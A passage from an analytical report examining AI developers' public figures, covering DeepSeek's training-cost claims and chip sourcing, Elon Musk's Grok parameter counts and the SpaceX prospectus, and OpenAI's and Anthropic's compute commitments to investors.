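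The table also omits the cost of training an early model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and DeepSeek didn't list this cost among the exclusions. V3 learned to reason from that model's outputs, which is partly why its post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours.

### Checking the arithmetic

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. The usual formula gives its pre-training compute:

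6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, DeepSeek's training compute works out to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. Meta's H100s averaged about 400 trillion when training Llama 3.1 405B, so the speed DeepSeek claimed is not implausibly high.

Epoch AI made a similar calculation and put utilization at about 23 percent of the H800's top speed in the 8-bit number format DeepSeek used. It found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs, and thought the real puzzle was why the run had been so expensive. It attributed the expense to V3's experts being spread across many chips, which must constantly send each other data. By its estimate, one step of this exchange could have taken 11 days over the whole run, and all the steps together more than the run's 55 days. DeepSeek reduced the delay by sending data while the chips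 were calculating and by favoring experts on nearby chips.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) offers a weaker check. It uses general scaling rules to predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figures. But it estimates the number of training tokens by applying Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to V3's total parameters. That ratio comes from dense models, which V3 is not, so the match may be partly luck.

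Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which is 11 times as many as V3. It also took between 11 and 12 times as many operations. DeepSeek therefore saved money almost entirely by designing a model that needed less computation, rather than by using its chips more efficiently than Meta did.

Outsiders can't verify how many tokens DeepSeek trained on. But even if it had secretly used twice as many, the same method would give a cost of about $11 million, which would still have been strikingly low.

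### How the press changed the figure

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by training V3 further in step-by-step reasoning. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on published tests. DeepSeek gave no cost for R1, and many journalists used V3's instead. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* said DeepSeek had claimed that R1 took only $6 million and 2,048 GPUs. Quartz (2026) was still making this mistake in April 2026, when it wrote that DeepSeek had "disclosed" that it built R1 for under $6 million.

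The bigger distortion came from people comparing the rental value of one training run with American companies' total AI spending, including data centers, staff, failed experiments and future models. By the end of January, the popular claim was that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost US companies billions, a comparison that does not appear in DeepSeek's report.

On January 27, Nvidia's shares closed 16.86 percent lower. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in history, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), which linked the fall to doubts about heavy investment in AI infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reported that the Nasdaq fell 3.1 percent and that Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10 percent. An AFP report that day, published by Fortune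 as *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), attributed the fall to the emergence of a "low-cost" Chinese model.

The $5.576 million figure can't explain the fall by itself, since it had been public for a month and R1 had been out for a week. R1's quality, its low price and the sudden attention came at the same time, and the cost figure gave investors a simple reason to think AI might need far fewer chips.

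### Replies from rivals and analysts

Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's achievement was real but normal. He accepted the $6 million figure but objected to what people were comparing it with. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, but declined to give an exact figure.

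He then argued that V3 was no cheaper than expected. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, so a model trained nine to twelve months after Sonnet should cost a third to a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models by about a factor of two, so a model eight times cheaper than Sonnet would be "on trend". If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper.

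Readers couldn't check any of the three inputs, which were either Amodei's own estimates or figures Anthropic kept secret. The public comparison with Meta is more favorable to DeepSeek. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million to train. V3 came out five months later, performed at least as well and cost 11 times less, whereas a fourfold annual decline would have cut the cost by less than half. Part of the gap probably reflects Meta's choice of a dense design, which may have been less efficient than whatever Anthropic was using. In both comparisons, though, the American model cost tens of millions of dollars, not billions.

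Amodei wrote in a footnote that "my main goal in this piece is to defend export control policies", and he had argued for stricter controls a few weeks before the market fell. Anthropic, where he is chief executive, also competes with DeepSeek and depends on investors who believe that better AI requires enormous spending. The company normally discloses little about its compute, but Amodei volunteered a rough cost when that helped his argument.

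In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis called the $5.6 million figure wrong as the cost of V3, and likened it to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, including more than $500 million on GPUs, and that operating the servers cost $944 million. Deccan Herald gave SemiAnalysis's server estimate as $1.3 billion, so either the firm revised it or the newspaper got it wrong. SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip industry, and it referred readers to its own Accelerator Model for the details behind its GPU count.

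Its estimate doesn't contradict DeepSeek's. The servers last for years, and DeepSeek shares them with the hedge fund that created and financed it, High-Flyer, which also uses them for trading. Patel and colleagues thought the two companies had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. That many chips could complete V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours of training in less than two and a half days.

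Some reports then made the opposite mistake. TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market* treated the total hardware bill as the cost of training R1 and said training costs were "in the billions not millions". A more useful number is what DeepSeek spent on all the computing behind V3, which lies somewhere between the $5.6 million figure and the hardware bill. DeepSeek has never published it. If V3's final training run made up the same share of R&D compute as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the total would be roughly $25 million to $58 million.

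### Claims about undeclared chips

SemiAnalysis believed that the 50,000 chips included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The H800s were probably legal, because the United States didn't ban their sale to China until October 2023. It had never allowed sales of the H100 there, so Amodei reasoned that any H100s must have been smuggled. He also admitted that he had misstated the reporting when he said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had fully complied with the export controls.

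Smuggled chips would matter a great deal for export policy but would hardly affect the cost of V3, because the number of operations depends on the model and its training text, and an H100 performs them at the same top speed as an H800. So DeepSeek could own thousands of undeclared chips and still have reported the final run correctly.

Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek would have saved money by using work OpenAI had already paid for. DeepSeek later told the referees of its paper in *Nature* that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that V3's web data would have included some AI-generated text. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, one referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be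 completely sure that R1 hadn't been trained on OpenAI's outputs, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested to him that DeepSeek hadn't needed them.

### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek gave a cost for R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). The total was $294,000, again at $2 per GPU-hour. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), divides this total into three parts.

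| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental version trained purely by trial and error | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for R1 to imitate | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The hours are consistent with the other details in the preprint. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips, or about 101,000 GPU-hours, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips. The total leaves out earlier experiments with a smaller model on older A100 chips and, more importantly, the training of V3, the model that R1-Zero and R1 were built on. Adding V3's cost brings it to about $5.9 million.

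Nearly eight months later, journalists repeated the mistake with DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1. Scientific American's article explained that this came on top of about $6 million for the base model, but its subheading said that DeepSeek had made R1 "for $300,000". ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with Amodei's 2024 projection that training a model might one day cost $100 billion, and concluded that the projection had been "completely shot down".

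The new figure tests a claim that Patel and colleagues made in January about DeepSeek's motives. They asserted that the R1 paper omitted compute because the true amount would reveal that DeepSeek had more GPUs than it acknowledged. Epoch AI, working from the published details of the training method, had estimated R1's additional cost at about $1 million. DeepSeek's eventual figure was less than a third of that, and the 512 chips it reported were a quarter of the cluster it had already disclosed for V3. Unless the later figure is false, DeepSeek had a favorable number in January that a company deliberately trying to look cheap would surely have published then.

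### What each side stood to gain

Export controls gave DeepSeek reasons to report a small number of legal chips. A company with smuggled H100s would want to point to its H800s. A low reported cost also makes the controls look futile, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites V3 as evidence that they can't completely stop China from building models close to the best. But a low cost could provoke tighter controls, which Amodei recommended. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also described the controls as a constraint, saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

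DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to look efficient. It charged $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Customers are more likely to trust that a low price will last if they believe the seller has low costs. Epoch AI thought the price gap came mostly from OpenAI's large markup, and SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek was making no profit on the service. DeepSeek had less reason than most developers to impress investors, because High-Flyer was paying for everything.

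National prestige shaped how others used the story. Amodei considered it geopolitically significant that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs. There is little sign that DeepSeek published the $5.576 million figure to gain that prestige, since the figure appeared in a technical report beside a statement of what it excluded. But DeepSeek did nothing conspicuous to correct the misreading. After January, the company and Liang largely disappeared from public view apart from a few product updates, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News.

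The misreading threatened American developers' budgets and their argument for chip controls. If $6 million were enough to train a competitive model, investors might ask why Anthropic and OpenAI needed billions, and officials might ask what the controls were achieving. Nvidia's interests were mixed, because it needed investors to believe in demand for chips but also wanted to keep selling them to China. On the day its market value fell by a record amount, it praised R1 as "an excellent AI advancement".

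No internal emails or testimony like those from the OpenAI lawsuit show why DeepSeek published V3's cost or withheld R1's. The only direct statement of purpose from either side is Amodei's footnote, which is about his essay, not Anthropic's decisions about what to disclose.

### Later low-cost claims

Other developers have since advertised low costs that cover even less of the training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists a cost of $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model with 46 billion active parameters. That figure covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s. Before that, MiniMax had further trained an existing model on 7.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At V3's cost per operation, that stage would have cost about $3.4 million, more than six times the advertised figure. Training the existing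 model would have been an additional cost.

DeepScaleR, a small reasoning model from 2025, reportedly cost about $4,500 for 3,800 hours on A100 chips. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes that figure from the developers' own report. The developers started with a small model that DeepSeek had already taught to reason using R1's answers. The $4,500 covers improving that model, but not the millions of dollars that others had spent on V3, R1 and the small model.

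These figures are useful to someone who wants to repeat the last step and can download everything before it, but they are a poor guide to what a company starting from nothing would need. IBM's disclosure for Granite 3 8B is more informative because it gives both the total cost and the cost of the final pre-training run.

### DeepSeek V4's missing price

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its pre-training, about three times the figure for V3 and just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. At V3's cost per operation, pre-training would have cost about $16 million. That is an outside estimate, because this time DeepSeek's introduction and its account of pre-training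 don't include GPU-hours, a dollar figure or a description of the training chips.

Others made claims about the chips used to train V4. Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips, said that DeepSeek had used its Ascend chips for part of the training of the smaller version, V4-Flash. DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia's, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Tom's Hardware nevertheless claimed that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain "entirely" by training on Ascend chips. In June the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. DeepSeek had already released that model, so the announcement doesn't show how DeepSeek pre-trained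 it. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

The best technical evidence points to Nvidia chips. Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. Their pattern depends partly on the type of chip that generates them, and traces of it survive in the finished model. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* matched the traces in both V4 models to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, which companies can't export to China without a US license. The method was right for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

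The traces show which chips DeepSeek used to create the models' starting values. They strongly suggest, but don't prove, that DeepSeek trained the models on the same chips. They don't show whether the chips were in China or whether anyone broke the law. Huawei's statement could also be true, since DeepSeek may have moved V4-Flash to Ascend chips for a later stage. For V3, the method indicates Hopper chips but can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it doesn't settle the January 2025 argument.

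Unemployment Labs estimates that training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000. At its figure of roughly $70,000 per chip, the central estimate implies hardware that would cost $140 million to $175 million, about ten times the $16 million estimate for the run.

DeepSeek named its chips when they were H800s, which it could have bought legally, and stopped naming them when the answer might have embarrassed Huawei or itself. This looks like selective silence, but DeepSeek hasn't explained it, and it may have wanted to keep technical details from competitors. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a mutual dependence that gives DeepSeek another reason to say little. DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power elsewhere, and Huawei needs a leading laboratory to prove that its chips can train good models.

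DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). If DeepSeek again lets anyone download the model, researchers can look for traces of Nvidia chips in it. Unemployment Labs found none in LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese company Meituan says it trained entirely on specialized AI chips.

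## Elon Musk's parameter counts for Grok

Elon Musk announces parameter counts for models that outsiders can't download, often months before the models come out. No other head of a leading American AI developer regularly gives such figures. DeepSeek, by contrast, gives its models' parameter counts in technical reports, and anyone can check them by downloading the models. Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023, five years after he left OpenAI's board. His rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026 and began selling shares to the public in June.

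### Six trillion parameters

On November 14, 2025, Musk spoke by video at a conference run by the fund manager Ron Baron. Baron told the audience that he and his funds had invested $350 million in Musk's social network X and in xAI, and that the stake was now worth $700 million (transcript in The Singju Post, *Fireside Chat Elon Musk at Ron Baron's 32nd Baron Investment Conference*).

Musk gave the next model, Grok 5, about a 10 percent chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, and Baron asked what breakthrough made that possible. Musk first said that Grok 5 would be the largest model he knew of, with 6 trillion parameters, whereas Grok 3 and Grok 4 were "based on a 3 trillion parameter model". He then mentioned better training data, tool use and real-time video, and said that Grok 5 would have much more intelligence per gigabyte than Grok 4. His explanation therefore included more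 than parameters, but the headlines were about the parameters. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* called the number "jaw-dropping".

Grok 5 wouldn't have been the largest model ever by parameter count, since Alibaba had described one with 10 trillion parameters in 2021. Musk also couldn't easily know how it compared with the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because those companies don't publish their models' sizes.

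Musk gave no active parameter count or number of training tokens for Grok 5, so the figure of 6 trillion parameters is little help in estimating its training compute. If Grok 5 is a mixture-of-experts model, as xAI's first model, Grok-1, was, and uses a share of its parameters on each token between Kimi K2's (about 3 percent) and DeepSeek-V3's (about 5.5 percent), it would have 190 billion to 330 billion active parameters. Training it on 15 trillion to 33 trillion tokens, roughly what DeepSeek used for V3 and V4, would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The real figure could easily lie outside that range.

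A larger model also costs more to run. R&D World, a trade publication, estimated that a 6-trillion-parameter model costs three to five times as much per token as models in GPT-4's class, even with a mixture-of-experts design. It noted that businesses increasingly prefer smaller models that are good enough at a small fraction of the cost.

At the same event, Baron said that xAI had built a data center with 100,000 GPUs, four times as large as anyone else's. The ratio is roughly right compared with Meta's 24,000-GPU cluster of 2024. By the end of 2025, though, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s across all its sites. Musk didn't correct Baron, and said that how fast a company can bring chips online is one of three things that decide who leads in AI.

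### Promised and actual dates

Musk sometimes meets his release dates. In February 2025 he told a summit in Dubai that Grok 3 was weeks away, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI's 'Scary Smart' Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025). xAI released it that month. Grok 5 has been much slower. Its first target was the end of 2025, according to the blogger batteryhob (2025), but Musk later told Baron's audience to expect it in the first quarter of 2026.

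In April 2026 Musk set out a schedule of intermediate models and their sizes. The first, Grok 4.3, was already out and had 0.5 trillion parameters. Grok 4.4 would have 1 trillion and Grok 4.5 1.5 trillion. The two accounts of the schedule, on BestHub and in *Grok 5 Musk's Secret AGI Masterplan Revealed*, come from minor websites, but they agree on the sizes, and later news reports match two of the three.

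xAI then finished training V9-Medium, the 1.5-trillion-parameter model underlying Grok 4.5. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* dates Musk's announcement of this to late May, and Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) to June 5. Both give mid-June as the expected release. The launch came on July 8, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*.

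| Date of claim | Model | Claimed size | Promised date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | – | Within weeks | Out the same month |
| 2025 | Grok 5 | – | End of 2025 | Postponed to early 2026 |
| November 2025 | Grok 5 | 6 trillion | First quarter of 2026 | Still a future model in November 2026 |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.4 | 1 trillion | Early May | In late June Grok on X still ran on a 0.5-trillion model |
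| April 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | Late May | July 8, about six weeks late |
| May or June 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | Mid-June | July 8, about three weeks late |

The size Musk reported for Grok 4.5 matched the one in his April schedule, but nobody outside the company has verified either number. His dates were less accurate, and every date he missed was too early, which suggests a bias. Still, large engineering projects usually run late, and a delay of three to six weeks is little evidence of deceit. Tech Times warned that Musk's timelines "have a long history of slipping", so an informed investor could allow for the bias. Grok 5 is a more serious case, because investors heard in November 2025 that training had begun and that the model was at most four and a half months away.

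### Three times larger or half the size

Free Press Journal and Tech Times described V9-Medium as about three times the size of v8-small, the 0.5-trillion-parameter model then running Grok. Tech Times wrote that the upgrade mattered "because of the jump in scale". But if Musk's November figure was right, V9-Medium was half the size of the model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4, and v8-small was a sixth the size of that model.

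There are ordinary explanations for this. Running a very large model for millions of users is expensive, and developers often train a small model to imitate a big one. Musk's phrase "based on" leaves open whether users ever talked to the full 3-trillion-parameter model. The names "small" and "medium" also suggest that xAI was planning a range of sizes. Whatever the reason, the developer that talks most about parameters seems to have replaced its main model with a much smaller one, and customers who read about a threefold increase would not have known.

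### The SpaceX prospectus

SpaceX published its prospectus on May 20, 2026, and amended it on June 1. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company told investors that it expected training of its next models "to scale toward multiple trillions of parameters". It said this "could represent a step change" in reasoning and overall intelligence. It also said that more parameters generally allow better reasoning. That is fair for models that are otherwise alike, but DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters.

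The passage gives no parameter count for any existing or future model, and it is much more cautious than what Musk told Baron's audience. One likely reason is that shareholders can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. The passage is also hard to reconcile with his earlier figures. If Grok 3 really had 3 trillion parameters, xAI had already reached "multiple trillions" in February 2025, and the step change was a return to that scale. An investor who read only the prospectus would have thought the scale was new to xAI.

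Journalists did the same. The TechCrunch article *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) called the plan "a dramatic boost". It also changed "toward" to "to", dropped the "could", and presented the step change as SpaceX's description of the next model. It said the target was now in the "audited annals of SEC history", but auditors check a company's accounts, not its predictions about models. The prospectus's cover warns that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) hasn't judged the document's accuracy.

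SpaceX added the sentence about parameters to the prospectus summary late. In the first confidential draft, the *DRS* sent to the SEC on March 30, the same passage didn't mention parameters. Instead, SpaceX boasted that Grok had reached the level of the best models in reasoning, mathematics, coding and other areas faster than its rivals had. By the May 7 draft, *DRS/A #1*, the company had narrowed that boast to a single test of scientific reasoning and added the forecast about size.

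The SEC had sent SpaceX 56 comments on April 24, more than twice the recent average for a first letter, according to *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026). They write that the comments led to several changes, including to the monthly user figures and the sections on shareholders' rights. Their account does not show whether the SEC prompted the sentence about parameters or SpaceX volunteered it.

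### One gigawatt

SpaceX was more specific about computing capacity. In March it put the combined computing power of its two Memphis-area data centers, Colossus and what it now calls Colossus II, at 0.7 gigawatts, yet it described itself as the first company to deploy "a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". In June it repeated that description and put the figure at about 1.0 gigawatts. SpaceX also mentioned extra power for running the buildings, which may have made up some of the difference in March, and "gigawatt-scale" is a loose phrase.

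The prospectus still helped correct figures circulating online. BestHub had written in April that Colossus II alone drew up to 2 gigawatts, twice what SpaceX later reported for both sites.

Not all of this capacity was for Grok. *Quoting SpaceX S-1* (Willison, 2026) notes that the filing linked Colossus II to the development of Grok 5, but *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (Axios, 2026) reports that SpaceX was also renting computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. One month of that rent is more than the $818 million that SpaceX's AI division, including X, took in during the first quarter of 2026.

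Before publishing its IPO filing, SpaceX removed an impressive number. The March draft gave the construction cost of the first clusters at Colossus II as $2.7 million per megawatt, against an industry benchmark of about $12.3 million. In June SpaceX wrote only that its costs were "considerably lower". Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* combined the deleted figure with Anthropic's rent and concluded that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month. This looks like the mistake people made with DeepSeek's $5.6 million, which was to treat part of the cost as the total. The deleted figure almost certainly left out the chips. At $2.7 million per megawatt, a gigawatt would cost $2.7 billion, but the AI division's capital spending came to $20.4 billion in the 15 months to March 2026. Recovering $20.4 billion from Anthropic's rent would take more than 16 months, even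 if running the data centers cost nothing.

### What SpaceX stood to gain

AI brought in 17 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and took 76 percent of its capital spending. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reported that AI made up 93 percent of the $28.5 trillion market SpaceX told investors it could pursue. Three days after trading began, Fortune's *Top analyst* (2026) cited an estimate that 71 percent of SpaceX's $2 trillion value came from AI. That is about $1.4 trillion, or more than 400 times the AI division's 2025 revenue. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) judged that the offering depended much more on expected growth than on the existing business.

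SpaceX said it would use some of the money it was raising for the "expansion of our AI compute infrastructure." The argument that larger models reason better therefore helped justify both the share price and the spending. There is no evidence, however, that investors paid more because of a parameter count.

The timing of Musk's posts was unusual. Executives normally say little between publishing a prospectus and selling the shares, because the SEC restricts publicity in that period. In *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*, The Information describes how Musk and SpaceX ignored this custom, for example by streaming an interview with him on X eight days before trading began. Musk also announced the completion of V9-Medium during these weeks. People who bought shares when trading began on June 12 could know the new model's size and its mid-June target, but they couldn't try it until July.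 Musk may have announced it then simply because training had ended.

Not everything Musk posted helped the sale. In May he wrote that the Anthropic contract was less durable than it appeared because it guaranteed only 180 days of revenue. SpaceX had left this out of its prospectus and added it afterward.

### Size and results

On June 28, 2026, Musk wrote that early tests put Grok 4.5 "close to, perhaps exceeding Opus", Anthropic's Claude model. He was less confident later. The Information headlined its report on his first address at Cursor, a coding assistant company that SpaceX had agreed to buy, "Grok Is Falling Behind". On November 10 he said that Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. A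 year earlier he had expected Grok 5 to be the smartest AI in the world "by a significant margin on every metric" by the end of March 2026.

This comparison shows that Musk's parameter counts were a poor guide to which developer had the better model. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Opus, so it's unclear whether a smaller model beat a larger one. Musk's admission is more believable than most of his claims about Grok because it was bad publicity for his own product.

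### Talkative but not transparent

Despite Musk's posts about Grok's size, xAI tied for last place in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. He typically discloses one favorable number that outsiders can't check, without the active parameters, training tokens or compute needed to interpret it. xAI was more open in 2024, when it let the public download Grok-1, so anyone can verify that the model has 314 billion parameters.

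Musk tells the public more about the size of his current models than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic do, and some of what he discloses is unflattering. He said Grok 4.3 has 0.5 trillion parameters, less than half as many as Kimi K2, which anyone could download nine months earlier. The figure made the next model look like a big advance, but a company that only wanted its models to seem large could have withheld it.

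The posts probably did xAI little harm, because rivals can do little with a total parameter count alone. The attention is also more useful to a company that is behind, and Musk told Baron's audience that xAI was "somewhat of an underdog".

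## Compute spending in OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements to investors

Unlike Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts for their leading models. They describe their scale to investors in gigawatts of computing capacity and in dollars, most of which they have yet to spend. Investors need these figures to judge how much money each company will have to raise and whether it can get enough chips.

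OpenAI has described its computing capacity in gigawatts more than other developers have, and Epoch AI notes that it is the only leading laboratory to have disclosed its capacity in this unit over several years. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent investors a letter in April 2026 that presented computing capacity as its advantage over Anthropic. Around the same time, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon. Amazon would invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and perhaps $20 billion more, so Anthropic may pay Amazon partly with Amazon's own money.

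Investors don't always welcome a large compute figure. In December 2025 Amodei told a New York Times conference that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reads this as a reference to Altman. By early April 2026, demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because of its heavy spending on compute, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). OpenAI sent its letter about two weeks later, possibly to present the same spending as a strength, but no published document gives OpenAI's reasons.

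### Stargate's $500 billion

On January 21, 2025, Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a company that would build data centers for OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that Stargate "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and would start deploying $100 billion immediately. It named SoftBank, Oracle, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and itself as the first shareholders, but didn't say how much each would put in. Its 2015 launch post had also named the funders behind the $1 billion pledge without saying how much each would give.

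Musk wrote within hours that the partners didn't have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong. Musk was running a competing AI company, and neither man published evidence.

In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites, which they said brought Stargate to nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of planned investment over three years. At the end of that year OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts in use from all its suppliers. The $500 billion covered what shareholders and lenders would pay for buildings and chips, and was not a forecast of OpenAI's own spending. OpenAI's main cost would be renting the buildings and chips.

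### The $1.4 trillion in commitments

In late October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of capacity at a cost of about $1.4 trillion. On November 6 he wrote that the company was looking at commitments of that size over eight years. The agreements that OpenAI and its suppliers had announced by then varied widely in how firm they were.

| Supplier | Announced size | Status in November 2025 |
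|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts, reportedly $300 billion over about five years | Signed contract, starting mainly in 2027 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Signed contract |
| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years | Signed contract |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Signed contracts |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips | Signed agreement, in stages from late 2026 |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips | Term sheet |
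| Nvidia | 10 gigawatts of chips | Letter of intent |

The four cloud contracts add up to about $610 billion, or 44 percent of the $1.4 trillion. The three chip agreements cover 26 gigawatts but had no published price. They overlap with the cloud contracts to an unknown extent, because some of the chips could go into data centers that Oracle or Microsoft runs. Dividing $1.4 trillion by 30 gigawatts gives $47 billion per gigawatt, close to common estimates of the cost of AI data centers, including chips. Altman may therefore have multiplied planned capacity by a standard cost instead of adding up contracts.

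OpenAI's actual spending was much smaller than its commitments. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. That puts 2025 spending at about $17 billion, so the commitments were worth more than 80 years of spending at that rate. OpenAI's near-term projections were also more modest. Muppidi's *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $235 billion on training and running models through 2028.

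OpenAI presented its compute figures alongside revenue of more than $20 billion for 2025. That revenue figure was an annual rate, which multiplies the latest month's sales by twelve. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025 was $13.1 billion.

CNBC also reported that OpenAI was now telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, and presented this as a retreat from $1.4 trillion. The two figures cover different periods, however, and could both come from the same plan. Suppose OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and increases its spending by 45 percent a year until 2030:

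50 + 73 + 105 + 152 + 221 ≈ $600 billion

If spending then grows by only 10 percent a year, the next three years add about $800 billion, and the eight-year total is $1.4 trillion. OpenAI hasn't published such a schedule, so investors can't tell whether it cut its plans or shortened the period it was describing. A shorter period would have been convenient when investors were worried about its spending. By September 2026 the total being cited had risen again. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) compared $750 billion for OpenAI with $517 billion for Anthropic.

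### Anthropic's pitch of 2023

In a fundraising deck that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, Anthropic gave investors a training compute estimate, a kind of figure it now withholds. The company projected that a future model, tentatively named Claude-Next, would take about 10²⁵ FLOP to train and be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. Anthropic expected to need $1 billion over 18 months.

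TechCrunch wrote that 10²⁵ FLOP was several orders of magnitude beyond the biggest existing models, but it was about four times the compute that the usual formula gives for Google's PaLM, released a year earlier. An investor who knew only the article would have greatly overestimated the planned jump.

The $1 billion must also have covered much more than the training run. At the speed Meta later achieved with its H100s, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7 million GPU-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. Older chips or higher prices might have made the run several times more expensive, but it would still have been a small part of the $1 billion. Amodei's later statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars is consistent with a training run of roughly the size given in the deck.

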